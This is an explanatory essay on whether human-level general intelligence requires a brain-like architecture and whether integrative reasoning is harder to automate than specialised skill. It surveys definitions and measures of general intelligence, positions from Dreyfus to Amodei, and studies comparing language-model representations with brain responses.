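# Does general intelligence need a brain-like architecture, and is it harder to automate than specialised skill?

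## Two separate claims about brains and general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, the ability of one machine to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, including kinds of work nobody prepared it for. Computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers have argued for decades about whether one machine could match people across that whole range, and what sort of machine it would have to be. Two claims recur in these arguments, often together.

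The necessity claim is that human-level general intelligence requires a brain-like architecture. The difficulty claim is that integrative reasoning is harder to automate than specialised tasks.

Architecture here means the fixed design of a system: its parts, their connections and how information moves between them, as distinct from what it learns. A design can resemble a brain in material, learning rule, layout or function, so anyone who claims that general intelligence needs a brain-like architecture has to specify which kind of resemblance they mean. Integrative reasoning means reaching a conclusion using facts and skills that may come from any domain and that nobody has listed in advance. A program that computes the tax due on a completed form does a specialised task, whereas an adviser reasons integratively when they notice that a client's divorce, a planned move abroad and a new pension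 rule all affect the same decision.

The main rival to the necessity claim is the scaling view, which holds that generality emerges when a simple learning system gets enough data, computation and varied training. The best-known historical argument for this view is in *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). He argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had outperformed methods that built in human ideas about how thinking works.

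### Neural networks, training and agents

Artificial neural networks began as a description of the nervous system. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added learning with the perceptron, which adjusted the strength of its connections with experience, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

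A modern network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and passes the total through a fixed function σ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights are the strengths of the network's connections, and they hold what it has learned. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. A program runs the network on an example, compares the output f(x) with the desired output y, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error over all n examples. That average is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong one answer is. The architecture usually stays the same during training.

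The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind almost all large language models. Each position in its input can draw on the others, so the network can connect a pronoun with a name a page earlier. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pre-training. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and act. Much of this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts something, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and new information reaches the model only through its input.

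An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. A language model on its own only produces output, so to act as an agent it needs a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If the model writes a command to open a file, the harness opens the file and returns the contents.

### The parts of the brain

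The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and neuroscientists think it has the main role in perception, language, planning and deliberate thought. Most of it is neocortex, which has roughly six layers of cells arranged in a broadly similar pattern across regions. Vernon Mountcastle argued that the power of the mammalian brain comes from reusing one computational unit, the cortical column. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) build AI software on that idea in *The Thousand Brains Project*. Researchers disagree about what the layers compute. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) counts dozens of mutually inconsistent theories. The hippocampus, a curled structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, seems to form new memories of events and places. Damage to it on both sides can leave a person with old knowledge but almost no ability to retain new experiences.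 The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, are thought to help select actions and to learn from reward which choices turn out well. The chemical dopamine carries much of the learning signal. It appears to follow a rule that Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out for machines in the 1980s, in which a learner corrects its forecast of reward whenever a later forecast differs from an earlier one.

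### Four positions

The necessity claim limits which designs could ever produce general intelligence. The difficulty claim is that general intelligence is harder to automate than specialised skill, which could be true even if many different designs would work. To show that neither claim implies the other, it is enough to describe how someone could consistently accept the necessity claim and reject the difficulty claim, and how they could consistently do the reverse. The two remaining combinations, accepting both claims and rejecting both, add only that accepting one claim doesn't require rejecting the other.

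The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held both claims, or something very close to them, in a 2007 essay on attempts to base AI on Martin Heidegger's philosophy. He gave the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor can usually get by with the horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition, which a programmer could list. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and a human handicapper who learns of such a fact can see that it matters. Dreyfus thought no method that searches stored representations could do this, because anything in experience can be relevant to anything else. He argued that people can do it because learning changes their brains so that relevant things draw their attention directly, and because they have bodies and needs that make things matter to them. He concluded that a machine would need a model of both the brain's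 dynamics and a body very much like ours, and he thought such a machine had no chance of being built.

This reasoning also assumes that the brain's way of handling relevance, or something close to it, is the only way. Without that premise, the difficulty of programming relevance does not show that a machine must resemble a brain. Dreyfus had an argument for the premise, at least against the alternatives he knew, but many people who move from one claim to the other have no argument for it.

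Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold a similar view but go further. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that intelligence is the product of the whole human organism in its surroundings, that mathematics cannot adequately model such a system, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They accept limited uses, and in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) they had already allowed that machines might master dialogue in highly restricted contexts. Their view makes the necessity claim trivially true, because if no machine can be generally intelligent, then no machine without a brain-like design can be. But on their view a brain-like design would not help either, and the necessity claim is only interesting to an engineer if some machine could be generally intelligent.

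Someone could accept necessity and reject difficulty, holding that the cortex runs a single learning method, that no machine without that method will be general, and that a machine with it will learn integrative reasoning the same way it learns any trade. Byrnes comes closest to this position. He expects that large language models will never reach human-level generality, and that their eventual successor will be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" like the one he attributes to the cortex. He points out that there are eight billion copies of basically one human brain design, and that a copy that wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He guesses that human-level AI of this kind will need about one consumer gaming graphics chip, even for training, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. These are forecasts,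 and he says he could be wrong about language models. The strict necessity claim also requires that no other design could work, which he doesn't argue.

If specialised skills are automated decades before anyone finds the general core of intelligence, that suggests the core is hard to discover. Once someone finds it, integrative reasoning may still be no harder to automate than accountancy. We also can't infer much about timing from the need for a discovery. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the landmarks on the way to present models: modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. At that pace, one more new idea could be a few years away.

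Gary Marcus, then head of the company Robust.ai, earlier took the reverse position, that general intelligence is harder to automate than specialised skill but doesn't need a brain-like architecture. In remarks reported in TechTarget's *How far are we from artificial general intelligence?*, he said that machines need not copy the brain neuron for neuron, but that deep learning "doesn't work for reasoning or language understanding". He wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, such as databases of linked concepts. He thought this would make machines work more like a human mind, so he fits the position only if "brain-like" refers to cells and wiring. The remarks are several years old, and the complaint about language no longer holds, but the position doesn't depend on it. Someone who accepts everything language models can do today can still expect open-ended reasoning to be the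 last ability automated, and expect the machine that does it to look nothing like a brain.

Many current critics of scaling could hold this position too. In a survey of forecasts for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate "scaling maximalists" from "paradigm shift advocates", who think deep learning needs substantial further ideas. They place Yann LeCun among the advocates. He argues that language models lack world models (internal models that predict how a situation will change), sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. A critic can argue all of this without accepting the necessity claim that the missing pieces must be laid out as they are in the brain.

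Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts neither claim. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he said that special techniques matter little compared with computation, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training and a goal that scales. He granted that language models start from random weights and need trillions of words, whereas a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He called this difference a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. His remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. This is close to the difficulty claim but not the same, because work that draws on many domains can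 still be easy to verify. A large piece of software can draw on as many domains as a Mars mission, but it comes with tests. Someone could also hold the scaling view and accept the difficulty claim, by supposing that integration takes more scale than specialised skill does.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

A living brain proves that a physical system can be generally intelligent, but not that such a system must resemble a brain. One generally intelligent machine with a different design would refute the claim that a brain-like design is necessary. Refuting the claim that such a design is sufficient would take a system that has it but isn't generally intelligent. A more modest claim is that copying the brain is a quicker or cheaper route to general intelligence. No single machine could refute that, because it is a comparison between routes.

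Whether a brain-like architecture is sufficient for general intelligence depends heavily on how much of the brain is copied. All mammals have a neocortex, and most of them do no science, so cortical columns alone are not enough for human-level ability. But Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory of the cortex could become a simulation able to do whatever the cortex does. It is hard to disagree, partly because a complete theory would, by definition, cover everything the cortex does. Real proposals fall well short of complete copies. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends training models on recordings of human brain activity, which it calls "a natural path to explore", but concedes that the recordings only approximate the activity and may not be enough.

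The same paper distinguishes "structural AGI", which replicates the brain's structure or an equivalent architecture, from "functional AGI", which replicates the brain's functions across a wide range of tasks. Structural AGI needs a brain-like architecture almost by definition, so the question worth debating is whether functional AGI needs one too.

Much of the literature on brain-inspired AI defends the usefulness of brain-like design rather than its necessity. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) suggests that AGI "may benefit" from a central hub coordinating specialised modules, modelled on a control network in the brain. It then describes the flexibility that such a hub would provide as essential for human-level intelligence. Both statements may be right, but the paper calls only the function essential, not the layout, so it does not support the claim that AGI needs such a hub. Clay and colleagues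 are more careful. They want a system that can eventually do anything the neocortex does, yet they call it "alternative, complementary" to deep learning, see no need to simulate the electrical spikes of real neurons, and leave large multiplications and protein structures to other technologies.

Even the argument over which level of the brain to copy is mostly about convenience. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports the view that the brain is needlessly complex and that engineers should borrow only high-level functions such as reasoning. It also cites an objection from Koene, who compared that plan to reverse engineering a computer chip by watching five cherry-picked programs run on it. If Koene is right, copying the low-level structure is the more practical way to copy a brain, but it doesn't follow that general intelligence requires copying one.

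Imitating the brain may also be a bad route to general intelligence. Danny Lange of the software company Unity, speaking at the same conference as Marcus, warned that imitating human thought could limit what machines learn. Sutton's essay describes a similar pattern in past research, where building in human knowledge helped at first but progress then levelled off. However, Sutton was criticising the habit of building in what people think they know about thinking. A learning rule taken from the brain, with nothing else built in, could be consistent with his argument.

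### AI in December 2026

Large language models have advanced well beyond the chatbots of 2023 and now work as agents, carrying out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. Amodei said in February 2026 that models were already writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, and that even the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, disagreed because he thought a truly intelligent system should not have to learn from the entire internet to become intelligent.

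## What general intelligence means and how it is measured

Agüera y Arcas and Bach could both be right, because one meant the range of tasks a system can attempt and the other meant how much it has to absorb first. Researchers have defined both ideas exactly. Other researchers start from the correlation between people's scores on different tests, or score machines on a list of human abilities. None of these definitions refers to how a machine is built, so none makes a brain-like architecture necessary by definition. Anyone who claims it is necessary has to argue that only a brain-like machine could do well on the chosen measure.

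### Success across many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they treat an agent π as a rule that takes everything observed so far and gives the next action. An environment μ returns a new observation and a reward after each action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this form. They cap the total reward in any environment at 1, and write V(π, μ) for the total that the agent can expect there. The agent's universal intelligence is then

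Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and that stays within the cap. K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The weights are meant to reward good guessing. A learner never knows for certain what environment it is in, and many hypotheses usually fit what it has seen. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 suggests 10 as the next number, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits and gives 58. Intelligent people choose the simpler rule, so Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. Complexity here doesn't mean difficulty, since an enormously complex environment could give full reward whatever the agent did.

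Suppose that only three environments existed, with complexities 3, 4 and 5 and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others has a total of 0.125. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three has a slightly higher total of 0.6 × (1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32), or about 0.131. To beat the specialist with the same score in all three environments, a generalist must score above 4/7, or about 0.57.

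This ranking is fragile because K depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the machine shifts any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines. But even one bit can reverse the order here. If the specialist's environment took 2 bits to describe instead of 3, the specialist would total 0.25 and the 0.6 generalist only 0.206. K also can't be computed exactly, only approximated. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, rejecting the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to motivate the definition. I think the problem with weights extends beyond this formula.

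 Anyone who adds up performance on different tasks has to decide how much each one counts.

### Efficiency of learning

Legg and Hutter illustrate flexibility with an example from chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless until engineers reworked it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet equates intelligence with this kind of flexibility. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors (the assumptions built in before it sees any data), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has practised. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and experience is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because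 a developer with unlimited data or built-in knowledge can produce it in a system that hardly generalises.

A program that starts with the best strategy for a thousand environments already stored would get full credit in all of them under Legg and Hutter's formula, which does not deduct for prior knowledge, but almost none under Chollet's definition. The definitions also differ in scope. The formula covers every environment a computer could simulate, including vast numbers that no person would care about, whereas Chollet thinks general AI should be compared with people and should start from similar basic knowledge. He designed the ARC puzzles to make that comparison.

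*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. A small child may learn a language faster than a professor, yet the professor can do far more. The professor's kind of ability matters at least as much to the claim that general intelligence is harder to automate than specialised skill, because that claim is about which work machines can do rather than how efficiently they learned to do it. Efficient learning becomes important when the work keeps producing problems unlike any in the training data.

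### The general factor in people and in models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. He proposed a single underlying variable, g, to explain this. Statisticians estimate g as the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically captures 40 to 60 percent of that variation, and that different sets of tests give almost the same g.

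Krakauer separates this statistical regularity from the idea that one mental capacity causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations would appear even without such a capacity if the tests drew on overlapping samples of many small processes. Nor can g define general intelligence for a single machine, because it describes differences across a population. A population of identical geniuses would have no g, because their scores wouldn't vary.

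The same arithmetic works on AI models. An analyst puts models in rows and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in columns, rescales every column to have variance 1, and looks for the weighted sum of columns that varies most. This sum is the first principal component, and with k benchmarks its share of the total variance is its own variance divided by k. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, that share would be

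(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Krakauer did this for 19 language models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The component accounted for 4.50 of the 5 units of variance, or 90 percent. Part of this is because later models are better at nearly everything. After he removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, the average correlation was 0.71 and the component's share fell to 77 percent, as the formula above gives. He thinks the factor has been weakening since models began to specialise in reasoning, but his lowest figure, 64 percent, comes from only four models.

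Other analyses also find a strong general factor, though its size varies. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that it explained 65.6 percent of the variance across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent and allows for two smaller factors. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), instead found three separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, the largest of which explained 33 percent. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the models tested and to benchmark collections that cover too little.

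The research group Epoch AI turns the general factor into a running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each model a capability, and the index fits them all together so that

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because different benchmarks share some models, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. The size of a gap on the scale is harder to interpret than the order because, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, benchmark data may show only that one model is better than another, not how much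 better.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component of the data behind the index accounts for about half the variance, and describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. A smaller component offers slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers some evidence for the deep world, reporting that models have improved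 at puzzles from an undisclosed game for which developers probably never trained them, but it still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question.

Unlike people, language models are designed to satisfy customers and replaced by new versions every few months. They also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers aim at known benchmarks. Any of these could produce a general factor without a general ability. For example, if twenty companies each sold a bundle of five unrelated programs, and the richer companies bought better programs of every kind, scores in all five fields would rise together across the bundles. A general factor would then explain nearly all the variation in scores, even though no program could do more than one thing.

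### Profiles of human abilities

Another approach is to list the abilities that people have and test a machine on each, rather than look for a common factor. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists have built from a century of test data. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

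| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models in August 2026, so newer models have no official score. The unevenness of the scores across abilities is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, because its weights stayed fixed after training. Developers can partly hide that gap by giving a model very long inputs, a workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion".

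Some of the gaps also overlap. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. This suggests that poor vision caused some of the points lost under reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a public model would score above 95 percent by the end of 2028.

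The total depends on its weights, as Legg and Hutter's does. Under equal weights, a system that cannot retain anything between sessions loses only 10 points, though Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether such a system is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give GPT-5 zero. That seems too harsh, because a person who can no longer form new memories may still reason well about a problem in front of them, and few people would deny that they have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a single total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

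A fixed list has one clear advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists settled the ten areas beforehand, so a developer cannot pass a system by choosing the areas where it excels. It also notes that the list measures coverage of many areas rather than the transfer to unfamiliar conditions that Chollet cares about.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, proposes a rival profile with no total score. It names ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Machines and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same private tests, and the results would show what percentage of people a machine outperforms in each faculty. Scoring above the median in all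 ten is a demanding standard, because most people, like machines, have uneven profiles. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Because human abilities correlate, the real proportion would be higher, but still below half.

### Breadth without integration

A profile shows how many kinds of task a system can do, but not whether it can combine several of those skills to solve one problem. The claim that general intelligence is harder to automate than specialised skill is about the second ability, and a system can have either ability without the other.

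In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block discussed a machine that looks up its replies in a table containing a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it talked. Nobody could build such a table even for conversations of up to a hundred words, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of a hundred words, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But the definitions of intelligence give different results for it. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the table scores exactly as well as a thinker who gives the same replies, because the formula depends only on which action follows which history. Under Chollet's definition it scores almost nothing, because it acquires no skills. It also doesn't reason integratively, because whoever filled it in had already worked out what was relevant to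 every case.

A chess grandmaster who has studied nothing else since childhood is the opposite case. They would lose points for general knowledge and mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. But if they heard about a rail strike, they might realise that a festival will have filled the hotels near the tournament, and phone an old friend in that city. Their expertise is narrow, but they can still combine the ordinary knowledge a situation requires.

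A switchboard that sends each question to one of twenty specialist programs could have a broad and even profile. But it would struggle with a client like the one in the earlier example, whose divorce, move abroad and pension all affect one decision. It would send the question to the tax program, which cannot take the divorce into account. Engineers could add a program for each combination of fields, but twenty fields have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. They could instead add a coordinator that decides which programs to consult and combines their answers, but then the coordinator would have to do the integrating.

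In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed that general intelligence could belong to a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, instead of to a single agent. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could expand to handle tasks that no existing service covered. Drexler also separated learning from competence. People learn and perform tasks with the same brain, but an engineering process can do the learning and deliver a program that only performs the task.

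This removes the need to build a million programs in advance, because the collection can add them as needed. But it still has to detect that the pension question depends on the divorce. Drexler could reply that detecting such links is a service like any other, which engineers can train a program to provide. If he is right, integrative reasoning is a specialised task, and the difficulty claim becomes a prediction that this service will be among the last to work well.

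Whether Drexler's collection counts as generally intelligent also depends on where one draws its boundary. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, partly because the brain has specialised modules too. They concede that this awkwardly makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their approach treats the collection as one system, which could be general even if every part were narrow.

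A large set of questions from separate fields isn't enough to test integration, because a plain switchboard could pass it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a legal example of the same problem. Good results on a legal test fit the labels "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a supplied text" equally well. Only a request that requires finding current law and comparing sources would distinguish between them. Similarly, a test of integration needs problems that don't reveal which fields are relevant.

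## What makes a system brain-like

Whether general intelligence needs a brain-like architecture depends on what "brain-like" means. People use the word for at least six kinds of resemblance between a machine and a brain: material, signalling, learning rule, layout of parts, function, and internal representations (the patterns of activity that stand for words, objects and events).

### Six resemblances at three levels

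David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued around 1980 that a full explanation of an information-processing system covers three levels: what it computes, what procedure it follows, and what hardware it runs on. A shop till, for example, computes totals. It could add decimal digits column by column or add binary numbers, using either gears or transistors. The procedure determines what the till computes, but different procedures can produce the same totals. Knowing that a till uses gears is not enough to work out what it computes or which procedure it follows.

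| Resemblance | Marr's level | Brain | Transformer | Necessity claim it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Hardware | Living cells | Silicon chips | Only living tissue can be generally intelligent |
| Signalling | Hardware, or procedure if the timing of spikes carries information | Brief all-or-nothing electrical spikes | Graded numbers, computed layer by layer | A general machine must compute with spikes |
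| Learning rule | Procedure | Connections change throughout life, apparently using signals available nearby | A training program works out how each weight affected the error, and the weights then normally stay fixed | A general machine must learn by the brain's rule |
| Layout | Procedure | Specialised areas, many with connections in both directions | A stack of similar layers that signals cross in one direction | A general machine must have specialised areas and feedback |
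| Representations | Procedure | Patterns of activity across many neurons | Patterns of numbers across many units | A general machine must represent the world as brains do |
| Functions | What is computed | Perception, memory, planning, control of a body | Text prediction and, after further training, reasoning and tool use | A general machine must do what brains do |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, layout could count as hardware because the brain's connections are physical, but a program can reproduce them on an ordinary chip.

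*Wetware network-based AI* traces the view that a system's material matters to Heinz von Foerster, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who equated cognition with life because they thought both consist in a system's ability to produce and regulate itself. On a strict reading of their view, no program on a chip would count as cognitive, however closely it copied a brain.

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to simulate an entire brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as the brain would. The simulation would copy everything in the table except the material, so a working emulation of a person would refute the claim that general intelligence needs living tissue. The strictest version of the necessity claim that still allows for intelligent software is that software must emulate a whole brain to be generally intelligent.

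At the other extreme, a system counts as brain-like if it is even loosely inspired by the brain. McCulloch and Pitts took little more from the brain than the idea of simple connected units, and by that standard every large language model is brain-like. The claim that general intelligence needs a brain-like architecture would then rule out only programs without neural networks, and most supporters of the scaling view could accept it.

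It is hard to tell from the brain alone where the truth lies between these extremes. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, called humans the only known agents capable of general intelligence. Spikes, feedback connections and a blood supply therefore accompany general intelligence in every known case, so we can't tell from these cases which features are essential and which are incidental.

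The answer also depends on how coarsely one describes the brain. *Brain-AI convergence* proposes that the neocortex and the cerebellum (a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement) learn by predicting what comes next and reducing the error, much as language models do. It also compares the neocortex to a hierarchy of transformer circuits. At that level of description, transformers may already be as brain-like as general intelligence requires. But they clearly differ from brains at the level of single connections, because no brain cell is known to receive the exact error calculation that adjusts each weight in a transformer.

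### Predicting brain responses from language models

Nobody designed language models to resemble brains inside, but many neuroscientists think they have come to do so. The usual evidence is a "brain score". Researchers give the same sentences to people in a scanner and to a model, and record the activity of the model's units. They then fit a weighted sum of those activities to the response at each point in the brain, and test the fit on sentences they held back. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, define the score as

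R² = 1 − (squared error of the model's predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A score of 1 means a model predicts brain responses perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average response. In an influential earlier comparison of 43 models, the transformer GPT2-XL explained all the variation in one dataset that wasn't noise. Even transformers with random weights did better than chance, so some researchers inferred that the architecture itself was somewhat brain-like.

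Feghhi and colleagues found a flaw in this test. The earlier researchers had randomly assigned sentences to fitting or testing, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both groups. Scanner readings taken close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading. A set of non-linguistic features that recorded only how close together sentences were within a passage beat GPT2-XL. It accounted for 81.5 percent of what GPT2-XL had explained in one experiment and 62.7 percent in another. When Feghhi and colleagues kept whole passages together, the random transformer explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already explained. Those two features and the fixed meanings of individual words also explained most of the trained model's score.

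Later tests have been stricter still. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required a model's activity to predict brain responses better than controls such as random features or the same activity shifted in time, and set three other requirements. None of the 146 comparisons passed. The method could detect a signal Jia had planted. In one dataset, repeated brain recordings matched each other on the test of overall pattern, but in another, recordings from different people did not. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that one alignment score kept 83 to 92 percent of its value after the researchers destroyed the correspondence it was meant to measure.

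Other evidence, however, suggests that some of the resemblance between language models and the brain is probably real. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori (2026) studied eight people listening to 200 sentences. The features that best explained their brain responses were those that carried the most general information in the language model, rather than its quirks. There is no obvious reason why an accidental fit would favour those features. But the resemblance covers only part of the brain, and the language network "is not the whole mind" (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026).

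Removing this resemblance is a more direct test of whether a model needs it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes versions of BERT, an early language model, that researchers trained to match brain recordings less well. In one dataset, the match fell significantly for six participants, with no significant change in the model's ability to predict words. Word prediction is a narrow measure, and other abilities might have suffered. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an experiment that instead steered ten models along directions they shared with brain recordings, which raised their reasoning accuracy by up to 13 points. This is evidence that the resemblance is useful, but the models could already reason without the steering.

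### Do all capable networks converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as neural networks grow and take on more tasks, their representations should converge on a single statistical model of the world. This should happen even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text, because both are partial views of the same world. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Brains also have to extract structure from images and sounds, so they should end up with representations similar to those of the networks.

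To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they found the k other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the k most similar captions. If A and B are the two sets of neighbours, the score for that item is

|A ∩ B| / k

and the overall score is the average across items. Unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) on n items, or 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that meant strong agreement obscured by noise or large differences still to explain. They had firmer results within vision, where, among 78 models, those that solved more tasks also represented images more similarly.

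The main criticisms concern measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider layers inflate some similarity measures, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. The paper estimated this inflation by shuffling which picture went with which caption. On one measure of overall geometry, correcting for it reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

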